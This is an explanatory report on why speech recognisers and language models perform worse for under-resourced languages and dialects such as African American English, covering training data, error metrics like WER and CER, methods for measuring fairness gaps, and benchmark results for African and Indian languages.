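# How speech and language models fail speakers of under-resourced languages and non-standard dialects

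## What makes a language under-resourced, and how do machines process it?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. A large language model is software that reads and writes text, and most chatbots and many voice assistants use one. Both learn from examples rather than from rules written by linguists. ASR software learns from recordings, some of them with transcripts, and a language model learns from very large amounts of writing. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and a few of these supply most of the examples. An under-resourced language is one with little digital text or transcribed speech to train on, however many people speak it.

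### Speakers and web pages

Developers take much of their training text from the web, so a language's share of web pages is a reasonable first measure of how much text a model can learn from. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted each language's speakers against its web addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), about 19% of the world's people speak English, but English accounts for 45% of web addresses. Hindi ranks third by speakers, with 7.6% of the world's people, but is not among the seven languages whose share of addresses the report lists separately. German and Japanese have far fewer speakers but account for about 6% and 5% of addresses.

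Hindi has little text online for its number of speakers, but a model learns from the total amount of text, and even a small share of the web can be a lot. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, classes Hindi as high-resource. Tagalog is a clearer example of a large language with little data. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, lists each language's share of pages in a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. Tagalog has 80 million speakers and 0.010% of the pages, while Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and 0.038%, or roughly 800 times as many pages per speaker. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's small share to Filipinos mostly using English online.

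These shares are rough. Common Crawl identifies languages with a program that recognises only 160 of them, so pages in thousands of other languages are not counted under their own language. Burkert and colleagues also think the program undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. That may partly explain why Tamil, with 85 million speakers, has the same share of pages as Basque, with 750,000. It does not explain Tagalog's share, because Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet.

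### Classifying and counting languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Many researchers still use this classification. Labelled data is data to which people have added the answers a system should learn, such as transcripts or translations. For each language, Joshi, Santy and colleagues counted the labelled datasets listed in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

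| Class | Name | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost nothing labelled | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
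| 4 | Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, fewer labelled datasets than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages. *MLAIRE* treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, and for languages without a class it uses a cut-off of one million public sentence pairs (sentences with their translations). *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the amount of Common Crawl text is a better guide than the Wikipedia measure, if the languages are identified correctly.

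*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) looked at 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models and datasets, and found no model for 2,171 of them. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had 10 models, and Chittagonian, with about 13 million, had one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

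Among languages with at least one model, having ten times as many speakers was associated with having only about twice as many models, and speaker numbers accounted for 30% of the variation in model counts. Official status seems to be a better predictor. The number of models per language falls more steeply after rank 116, and nearly all the languages ranked higher than that are official languages of a state or an international body. A model's presence on the site proves only that somebody made an effort, as Occhini and colleagues point out, so the number of languages without a *usable* model is probably well above 2,171.

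### Languages, dialects and standards

All of these counts need a list of languages, but linguistics has no strict test for what belongs on one. When Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) built the recogniser described in *Omnilingual ASR* at Meta for more than 1,600 languages, they adopted the convention that a candidate language is anything with its own code in ISO 639-3, an international standard. The codes do not always match how speakers think of their own speech, and some are very broad. One code for Malay covers 36 others, including Indonesian.

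Politics affects which variety of a language becomes the standard, because governments, schools and academies decide which one gets an official spelling and a grammar book. The standard variety is then used in schools, government and most published text. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled standard in their benchmark, and they concede that deciding which ones qualify is sometimes politically sensitive. They excluded Kurdish because it has two competing standards, two scripts and no single authority to choose between them, not because of its sounds or grammar. They included Arabic because it has Modern Standard Arabic, although the varieties people speak differ from it.

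Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, object to the common label "low-resource" because, in their view, it treats institutions' failure to invest in a language as a defect of the language itself. They compared 7,613 languages and placed 27% in a group that is strong in daily life but nearly absent online. They loosely describe these as languages with millions of speakers, but the group's cutoff for speakers and everyday use is an above-median score, which much smaller languages can reach.

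A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular sounds, words and grammar, and the word implies no defect. Even a dialect of a well-resourced language can lack data, because most published writing follows the standard variety. African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, is the best-documented example. One of its rules uses "be" to express a habit, as in "he be driving". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for AAE in 12 open collections of mostly English training text. In all but one collection, which was restricted to educational pages, AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents.

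Even those figures may be too high. When native speakers of AAE checked a sample from one collection, they found its features in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Cleaning the data reduces the share of AAE further. In C4, a widely used collection, a filter that drops pages containing blocked words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had marked as AAE.

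### From sound to text

Meta published the design of *Omnilingual ASR*, so it is a convenient example of how a recogniser works. A microphone records sound as a long series of numbers. A small network cuts this series into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 20 milliseconds, and turns each window into a list of numbers that describes it. A second of speech yields about 50 lists.

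The encoder, the part of the recogniser that represents the sound, then recalculates each list using the others, so its description of the same hiss varies from word to word. In the largest version, the encoder has about 7 billion parameters, the values set during training.

The decoder writes text from the encoder's output, and Keren and colleagues built two kinds. The simple one is a single layer that scores every possible character for every window. Its training method, connectionist temporal classification, matches windows to letters without boundaries marked by hand. The larger decoder resembles a language model. It writes one character at a time, based on both the sound and the characters already written. It learns what text usually looks like, which helps with a mumbled word but can cause errors when a speaker says something that was rare in the training transcripts.

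### Learning without transcripts

Transcripts are expensive, because somebody has to listen and type. Self-supervised pre-training avoids part of the cost by learning patterns from recordings that nobody has labelled. For this Keren and colleagues used a method from 2020 called wav2vec 2.0. The software hides stretches of a recording. For each hidden window the network must pick out the missing piece from 101 candidates, 100 of which come from other hidden parts of the same recording. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

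$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t))}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q}))}$$

Here $c_t$ is the encoder's description of the hidden moment $t$, $q_t$ is the true piece, sim measures how alike two lists of numbers are, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. The quantity shrinks as the description resembles the true piece more than it resembles the 100 wrong ones. To make it small, the network has to learn how speech sounds relate to one another.

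The team pre-trained on 4.3 million hours of speech. Sampling languages in proportion to their hours would have let the biggest ones dominate training, so within each source of recordings the team sampled each language in proportion to the square root of its share. A language with one ten-thousandth as many hours as another in the same source therefore gets one hundredth as much training time.

The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, targeted set of examples. For a recogniser, the examples are recordings with transcripts, and the system learns to spell only at this stage. Meta commissioned 3,350 hours of recordings in 348 languages for this purpose, or about ten hours per language. Ten hours would teach an untrained network very little, but they are more useful to an existing model because of transfer, in which what a model has learned from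 some languages helps it with another. Meta's team also trained a version for languages outside the training set. The user supplies a few transcribed recordings, and the model uses them as a guide to transcribe a new one. Keren and colleagues say that this does not match full training.

Transfer works better between languages with similar structure, and the languages with plenty of data do not cover the full range of structures. Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of the 1,139 categories in a database of grammatical features occur only in languages of classes 0 to 2. As an example, they compare Amharic and Arabic, which belong to the same family. Amharic has nine of those 549 categories and Arabic has none. A multilingual system that matched English sentences to their translations failed 61% of the time for Amharic and 8% for Arabic. The comparison is suggestive at most, since Amharic also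 has far less data.

### How a language model writes

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and a language model reads and writes each token as a unit. Words from under-resourced languages tend to break into more tokens than English words do, which causes problems of its own. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeats this task an enormous number of times. Training lowers $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The correct answers come from the text itself, so this too is self-supervised learning. To write, the model chooses a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

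*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews why models learn rare material poorly. Each training example adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so the total adjustment toward a pattern is proportional to how often the pattern appears. If a model were trained on web pages in the same proportions as Common Crawl, about one page in 10,000 would be in Tagalog, and adjustments made for English could overwrite what the model had learned from those pages.

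After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. People judge which answers are better, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Badhe and colleagues note that the judged answers are few and come mostly from common material, which pushes the model toward a generic style. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before choosing the next one, and the right word in a rare language or dialect may be among those discarded. The review describes these mechanisms but does not measure how much each contributes.

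A synthetic voice turns text into sound, roughly the reverse of what a recogniser does. A voice assistant may use a recogniser, a language model and a synthetic voice in sequence, so it can transcribe a speaker's words well but answer badly, or the reverse.

### Why voice matters

People can type questions to a model only if they can read and write the language. *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen* (González Senosiain, 2026) quotes a speaker at a September 2026 summit in Accra who said that language technology in Ghana is "not a text problem. It is a voice problem." Some of the people who could gain most from a model in a local language speak it but do not read. Keren and colleagues add that without a speech recogniser, recordings of folktales and political speeches in a mainly oral language cannot be searched, and its speakers have no dictation, subtitles or voice search.

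The speaker in Accra contrasted the 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with the 16 hours that a local project had. The contrast is somewhat unfair because Whisper's hours cover many languages. Sixteen hours is also more than Meta commissioned for a typical language. A small project does not need as much audio as Whisper if it can fine-tune a model that somebody else has pre-trained.

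Raw speech may also be easier to find than text. According to World Bank figures, English accounts for 45% of web addresses but only 21% of YouTube videos. Hindi accounts for 7.6% of the videos, the same as its share of the world's speakers. But videos seldom come with careful transcripts, so they are more useful for pre-training than for fine-tuning.

A speech recogniser also has to output text, which is awkward for a language without an agreed spelling. Keren and colleagues accepted only languages with an established writing system. Some fluent speakers of these languages were still not comfortable writing them, so typists produced the transcripts, or someone digitised handwritten notes later. Inconsistent spelling was one of the most common faults in the transcripts.

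## How is a recognition gap measured, and when does the figure mislead?

A recognition gap is the difference in recognition error between two languages or two groups of speakers. To measure one, researchers run a recogniser on recordings that people have transcribed and count the places where its output differs from the human transcript, called the reference. Counting these errors is easier than making sure that a difference between two counts comes from the recogniser, and not from the spelling of the reference or the particular people recorded.

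### Counting errors

Software lines up the two transcripts word by word, in whichever way gives the fewest errors. A wrong word is a substitution, a missing word is a deletion and an extra word is an insertion. Word error rate (WER) is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the reference:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. A recogniser can insert any number of words, so WER can exceed 100%. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested ten recognisers on Indian languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe reached a WER of 167% on difficult recordings in Assamese.

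Character error rate (CER) applies the same calculation to characters, including spaces. Suppose a speaker of AAE says "she be working late on Fridays" and a recogniser writes "she is working late on Friday".

| Reference | she | be | working | late | on | Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | is | working | late | on | Friday |
| Error | | substitution | | | | substitution |

Two of the six words are wrong, so WER is 33%. Writing "is" for "be" changes two characters, and the missing "s" is a third error. The reference has 30 characters, so CER is 10%.

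Neither figure measures how much meaning the transcript lost. The speaker used the habitual "be" to describe a routine, but the transcript describes a plan for one Friday. If the recogniser had written "she be workin late on Friday's", WER would also have been 33%, but the meaning would have been preserved. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives the example of "gonna" and "going to", a harmless difference that counts the same as a misheard word in a police interview or a medical record.

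Some newer measures compare the meaning of two transcripts instead of their words. These measures need a model that represents meaning well. Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* that such a model is expensive to train and may perform poorly for a language with little data.

An overall WER can also hide which feature of a dialect causes trouble. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with African American speakers. They looked at two features of the dialect: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". The missing verb had the larger effect on utterance WER. The dropped consonant mostly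 affected whether the recogniser got that word right, and its effect on WER was statistically significant in only one of the five systems. A developer who looked only at WER could conclude that dropped consonants hardly matter.

### Long words, unsettled spelling and tone

WER works reasonably well for English, which has fairly short words and mostly fixed spelling. It is less reliable for comparing languages, because a word in one language can hold as much as a sentence in another. Tatar adds several endings to a word, and *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) gives an example of one Tatar word that takes seven words in English. One wrong sound in the Tatar word gives a WER of 100%, while one wrong word in the English version gives 14%. Japanese, Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so their WER depends on how the evaluator splits the text.

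Spelling causes a similar problem. Thennal D K and colleagues collected pairs of correct transcripts of the same speech. In the Māori sentence "He rorohiko utu nui tāku", for example, "rorohiko" can also be written "roro hiko". Scoring one version against the other gives a WER of 40% and a CER of 4.2%. For English, researchers usually normalise both transcripts before scoring, using rules that turn variants such as "colour" and "color" into one form. Each language needs its own rules, and researchers who test hundreds of languages often simplify this step or leave it out. A language without such rules can then look worse than English partly because of the scoring.

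In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of spelling in 22 languages. They asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output. The average WER between the corrected transcripts and the original references was 20.4%, although humans had approved both. Some of the difference came from mistakes in the references and from unclear audio. To isolate spelling, the team used a language model to list valid variants of each word, and 61 native speakers corrected the lists. The team then rescored the recognisers, accepting any listed variant.

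Counting valid variants as correct reduced the best recogniser's WER by 6.3 points on average. Its WER fell from 30.1% to 16.0% for Malayalam and from 11.7% to 8.1% for Marathi, which has more settled spelling. The gap between the two languages shrank from 18.4 points to 7.9 with no change to the recogniser. Differences between systems also shrank. In Tamil, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 17.4 points behind the best recogniser to 4.3.

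The test recordings can distort the figure in the opposite direction if they are cleaner than ordinary speech. *Vimarsha* has one set of recordings collected from volunteers in the field and another of internet video clips chosen for being difficult. The best systems had error rates of about 10–15% on the first set and 27–34% on the second, even with valid spelling variants accepted. A WER therefore measures a recogniser's performance on a particular set of recordings. If one language's rate comes from clean audio and another's from noisy audio, the difference between them is not a recognition gap.

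Thennal D K and colleagues recommend CER as the main measure for work in many languages. They asked 20 people per language to rate four recognisers' transcripts of 50 recordings in English, Malayalam and Arabic. Rankings by CER matched the raters' rankings modestly better than rankings by WER did, with the average correlation rising from 0.70 to 0.75 for English, from 0.47 to 0.51 for Malayalam and from 0.41 to 0.46 for Arabic. But CER can also make a recogniser look better than it is. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues note that on Indian-language keyboards a single wrong character can force a user to retype the whole word.

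Tone is a further difficulty. In Yoruba, the pitch of a vowel can distinguish one word from another, and the spelling marks high and low tones with accents. A recogniser that gets every consonant and vowel right but one tone wrong has still written the wrong word. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, separated these errors with two other measures.

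Feature error rate (FER) describes each sound by up to 24 features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or the lips close. When the recogniser writes one sound in place of another, the cost is the share of the relevant features that differ:

$$\mathrm{cost} = \frac{\text{relevant features that differ}}{\text{all relevant features}}$$

FER adds these costs to those of missing and extra sounds, then divides the total by the number of sounds in the reference. Writing "d" for "t" counts as a full error in CER but as less than a tenth of an error in FER, because the two sounds differ only in the vibration of the vocal cords. Tone error rate (TER) is a similar calculation using only the tone features. Chen and colleagues applied all four measures to English, Yoruba and Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language absent from the model's pre-training. The table gives their best system's results on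 ordinary speech.

| Language | WER | CER | FER | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.1% | 16.7% | 14.4% | not applicable |
| Yoruba | 78.8% | 30.5% | 15.1% | 37.2% |
| Uneme | 99.7% | 46.1% | 26.7% | 40.2% |

Yoruba is 28 points worse than English by WER but less than one point worse by FER. The recogniser identified the features of Yoruba sounds about as well as those of English sounds, but got more than a third of the tones wrong. A developer can tell from this that pitch needs work, but a Yoruba speaker needs whole words, and four in five of them would be wrong. These were also weak experimental systems that got about half the English words wrong, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best recognisers handle Yoruba. Calculating FER also requires a reliable way to convert spelling into sounds, which is easy for Yoruba and Uneme because they are spelled much as they sound,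 but harder for many other languages.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Even when two error rates are sound, there is more than one way to compare them. The absolute gap is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. The ratio is one rate divided by the other. In this invented example, a company replaces its recogniser:

| | Group A's WER | Group B's WER | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
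| Old recogniser | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| New recogniser | 3% | 9% | 6 points | 3 |

Both groups are better off and the absolute gap has shrunk, but group B now gets three times as many errors as group A instead of twice as many. The company could accurately report that the gap had narrowed, and a critic could accurately report that it had widened. The absolute gap better reflects the extra work for a user in group B, who has six more errors to correct in every hundred words. The ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors are distributed, and it can become very large when the better-served group has almost none.

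With real recognisers too, the absolute gap between groups can shrink while the relative gap grows. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States. They used it to compare two recognisers from Meta, one larger and trained on far more audio than the other. The gap between the income groups with the highest and lowest error rates was 3.14 percentage points with the smaller recogniser and 1.88 with the larger, but the relative gap rose from 31% to 38%.

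Researchers also use "relative gap" for several different calculations. Veliche and colleagues divide the absolute gap by the worse group's error rate, while others divide it by the better group's rate or the overall rate. For the new recogniser in the invented example, dividing by the worse group's rate gives 67%, and dividing by the better group's rate gives 200%. Mistakes in such figures are easy to miss. Veliche and colleagues list a relative gap between native and non-native speakers of 41% for the small version of Whisper and 46.8% for a large version, and conclude that the gap is wider for the large version. But the error rates in the same table give 38% for the large version, so its gap was narrower.

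Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate recogniser for Black speakers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 8.5% for them and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of about 3. The least accurate, an older wav2vec 2.0 model, had rates of 41.6% and 26.3%, a ratio of about 1.6. Someone who chose the model with the lower ratio would pick wav2vec 2.0, even though its error rate for Black speakers is nearly five times as high. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's error rate alongside the ratio.

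### Averaging by speaker

The simplest way to calculate a group's error rate is to average over all its recordings, but this gives more weight to speakers who recorded more. Suppose one of a group's three speakers makes 80 recordings with an average WER of 40%, and the other two make ten each with an average of 10%. The average over recordings is 34%, although two of the three speakers have a rate of 10%. If each speaker counts equally, the average is 20%.

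Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend the second method. For a group $G$, in which speaker $s$ made the recordings $U_s$, the error rate is:

$$M(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G}\left(\frac{1}{|U_s|}\sum_{u \in U_s}\mathrm{WER}(u)\right)$$

The inner sum gives each speaker's average, and the outer sum averages those results across speakers. This also avoids the statistical error of treating one person's recordings as independent evidence about the group, since they share a voice, an accent and often a microphone.

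The choice of method may change which group appears worst off. Among ethnic groups in Fair-Speech, Hispanic speakers had the highest plain error rate with Meta's larger recogniser, at 5.09%, compared with 4.90% for Black speakers. Veliche and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between individual speakers, and in that model Black speakers had about 1.85 times the error rate of Hispanic speakers. A reversal that large may mean that a few unusual speakers strongly influenced the plain rates.

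### How many speakers are enough?

If the number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings, a study needs enough people in each group. Herron and colleagues derive the minimum for a comparison of two groups of equal size:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of speakers in each group, $\delta$ is the gap the study should be able to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers in the same group. $z_\alpha$ depends on the risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and $z_\beta$ depends on the chance they want of detecting a real gap.

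Herron and colleagues take a gap of 10 points ($\delta = 0.1$) and a standard deviation of 15 points ($\sigma = 0.15$). They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which makes $z_\beta$ 0.84. They describe a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in a single direction chosen beforehand. For that test $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and the formula gives:

$$n > \frac{2 \times (1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.1^2} \approx 28$$

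Their own answer is about 35, which matches a two-sided test, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and the gap can be in either direction. The larger figure is safer to plan with, because researchers do not always guess the direction correctly. On Fair-Speech, for example, several recognisers made more errors for native speakers of English than for non-native speakers.

A study needs four times as many speakers to detect a gap half as large. With the same standard deviation, a two-sided test for a gap of 5 points needs about 141 people per group. Fair-Speech has 180 Black and 124 white speakers, but only 22 Pacific Islanders and 17 people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. More recordings from each of those 17 people would make their individual error rates more precise, but would not show whether those 17 people are typical of the group.

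A test can detect a very large gap with few speakers. In *Vimarsha*, the most accurate recogniser had a WER of 55% in Koppal, a district in the north of the Indian state of Karnataka, and 18% in Hassan, in the south. The test set has fewer than ten Kannada speakers per district on average. If the standard deviation is again 15 points, three speakers per district would be enough to detect that gap. But this calculation assumes that the two districts were chosen in advance, because among 356 districts, a few will have extreme rates by chance.

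Training adds another source of chance. Developers set a random seed, a number that determines the order in which a model sees its training examples, among other things. For *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the same recogniser six times, changing only the seed. The six versions' error rates differed by no more than 0.04 points on ordinary test recordings of read English, but by up to 4.68 points for Black speakers on Fair-Speech.

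To compare ethnic gaps, the team divided the difference between the highest and lowest group rates by the overall rate. They found that if two systems are each trained once, their figures must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed the difference that a change of seed can produce. The experiment covered one family of models in English, and more varied training data reduced the effect of the seed. This seed effect makes small improvements from a new training method hard to trust if the developers trained the model only once, but it does not cast doubt on the gap in a particular finished product, which users experience whatever its cause.

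### Confounding in Fair-Speech

A gap between two groups can also come from a confounder, another trait that is more common in one of them. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 10% for Black speakers and 4% for white speakers, and gender makes no difference. If three quarters of the men in a test set are Black and three quarters of the women are white, the average WER is 8.5% for men and 5.5% for women. This 3-point difference comes entirely from the racial makeup of the two groups.

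Equipment can also be a confounder. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, so a recogniser that is equally accurate for both in a studio may be less accurate for women over the phone.

Speakers in Fair-Speech reported their own gender, age, ethnicity, income and first language. The dataset has an imbalance like the one in the invented example, with many more of the Black speakers' recordings coming from men than from women. Veliche and colleagues noted this but did not compare men and women within each ethnic group. With a large version of Whisper, WER was 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women. It was 7.5% for people aged 31 to 45 and 3.7% for people aged 46 to 65.

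Herron and colleagues found these gaps suspicious. Voices change little in middle age, so the 31–45 group should not stand out, and the difference between men and women was much larger than in comparable studies. They repeated the analysis with a medium-sized Whisper model and two recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0. They removed very noisy recordings and speakers with extreme error rates, and averaged the results by speaker. Then they compared only groups that differed in a single trait, such as men and women of the same age group, ethnicity, income and first language.

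The age and gender gaps disappeared on average, but the ethnic gap remained. Being Black was associated with more errors than average and being white with fewer, regardless of other traits. This also helps explain why native English speakers had seemed to do worse than non-native speakers. When Herron and colleagues separated native speakers by ethnicity, only Black native speakers had clearly higher error rates than the other groups.

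All three recognisers showed the gap for Black speakers, as did the nine that Ginjala and colleagues tested. The absence of an average gender gap is less certain, because dividing 593 people by five traits leaves few in each group. Men had much higher error rates than women in some of these small groups and much lower rates in others. Herron and colleagues also averaged by speaker, which conflicts with the report in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* that Fair-Speech does not identify its speakers.

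Differences in wording could still contribute to the ethnic gap, because the speakers in Fair-Speech made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* mistakenly describes them as reading the same sentences, which would rule out such differences. Herron and colleagues found that the share of words outside an English dictionary varied little between groups, but that check would not detect differences in grammar such as habitual "be", since "be" is itself a dictionary word.

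Fair-Speech also doesn't record which dialect people speak. Ethnicity is only a rough substitute, since many Black Americans do not speak AAE, or use it only with some listeners. Herron and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech recognition error rates were similar for Black speakers from Rochester, New York, and white speakers. If features of AAE cause most of the extra errors, an average over all Black speakers understates the gap for people who use the dialect most.

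## How much worse is recognition for languages with little data, and why?

Recognisers make several times as many errors in languages with little transcribed speech as in languages with plenty of it. The size of the gap depends on the recogniser and, to a surprising degree, on whether people in the test recordings are reading aloud or talking freely.

### Omnilingual ASR

The broadest results come from Omnilingual ASR, Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. In November 2025, Keren and colleagues sorted its languages by how much transcribed speech each had in the training data, then counted how many the largest model transcribed with a character error rate (CER) below 10%.

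| Transcribed training speech | Languages | CER below 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

The mean character error rate (CER) was 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours of data and 18.0% for those with less than 10. Even a CER below 10% can leave many words wrong. In a later test on African languages, the same model had a median CER of 9% and a median word error rate (WER) of 34%.

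By this count the middle group did as well as the top group, so accuracy seems to drop below about ten hours of data. But Meta probably tested the languages above and below that line on different kinds of speech. For more than 1,100 languages, it had clean recordings of a handful of speakers per language reading aloud, mostly from religious texts. For most of the languages it added itself, it had about ten hours of people talking freely. One version of the recogniser had a mean CER of 3.1% on the readings and 20.8% on the free speech that Meta commissioned, a larger difference than the one between the top and bottom groups. Keren and colleagues warn against comparing error rates across these collections.

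One of their experiments helps separate the effect of data from the effect of speaking style. They trained the model with and without the new recordings of free speech, then tested both versions on more speech of that kind. The new recordings cut CER from 47.0% to 22.6% for languages with no other training data, and from 39.5% to 11.5% for 13 languages that other collections already covered. Both groups were tested on the same style of speech, so the remaining difference of 11 points suggests that the amount of data matters too. This estimate is rough, because 13 languages is a small sample and they may have been easier to recognize for other reasons.

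Keren and colleagues also compared the largest Omnilingual ASR model with Whisper large-v3 on 81 languages from FLEURS, a set of recordings of people reading sentences originally from English Wikipedia. Omnilingual ASR had an average CER of 5.6%, and Whisper 22.6%. Omnilingual ASR was more accurate in 65 of the 81 languages, including 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken. Whisper's average is high mainly because it fails badly in many languages. On a separate set of eight well-resourced languages, Whisper was slightly more accurate, with a CER of 2.0% against 2.4%.

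Some of Omnilingual's lead on FLEURS may come from Meta's training data, which included recordings from the same collection. When the team trained a smaller model without those recordings, its CER on FLEURS rose from 12.0% to 21.0%. The averages also hide languages that the models recognize poorly. Pashto has tens of millions of speakers, yet *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* reports a WER of 48.0% on FLEURS for the smallest Omnilingual model (2026).

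### Two tests on African languages

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 publicly available recognisers on 39 African languages, using about 199,000 recordings from six public collections. Versions of Omnilingual ASR were the most accurate. The largest standard version had a median word error rate of 34%, and a version designed to learn new languages from a few examples had 32%, compared with 98% for Whisper large-v3.

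The paper's median WERs by language family look far worse than a third: 96% for Afrikaans, the only Indo-European language in the test, 99% for the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Zulu, and 100% for the Afroasiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. These figures pool all 52 models, 19 of which learned only from English. Eleven models, all from Meta, had median WERs between 32% and 54%. The other 41 had 96% or more, so a median over all 52 is almost inevitably very high. It describes the result of picking a model at random, whereas someone who needed Afrikaans transcripts would look for one that worked well on Afrikaans.

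Pooling also weakens the paper's conclusion about Arabic. Arabic has more data than most of the 39 languages but had the highest median CER, above 90%. *PazaBench* takes this to suggest that a difficult script can outweigh plentiful data. But a model trained only on English writes in Latin letters, so it gets nearly every character of an Arabic transcript wrong however much Arabic data exists. The differences between families persisted, though slightly weaker, when the team removed the English-only models, but several of the other models also have little training in African languages.

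Even the best results may somewhat overstate accuracy. Meta trained Omnilingual ASR on recordings from all six collections in the test. One of them, NaijaVoices, has no fixed split between training and test recordings, so the *PazaBench* team drew its own sample, which may include recordings Meta trained on. Muchai and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap and advise readers to use the results to rank models, not to predict accuracy on new speech.

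*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) concentrates on spontaneous speech, including interviews and podcasts. The table gives the average WER over 14 African languages for three of its five recognisers, next to results on an older test of mostly read speech.

| Recogniser | Mostly read speech | Spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 | 20.6% | 23.8% |
| Omnilingual ASR, 7B with the simple decoder | 27.2% | 32.2% |
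| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.8% | 32.1% |

On average, two of the three models did worse on spontaneous speech, but not in every language. Omnilingual's WER rose from 23% to 36% for Yoruba and fell from 22% to 10% for Kinyarwanda. Awobade and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included speech similar to some of the newer recordings. That is plausible for Omnilingual, because more than half of the spontaneous test comes from African Next Voices, a project whose recordings are also in Meta's training data.

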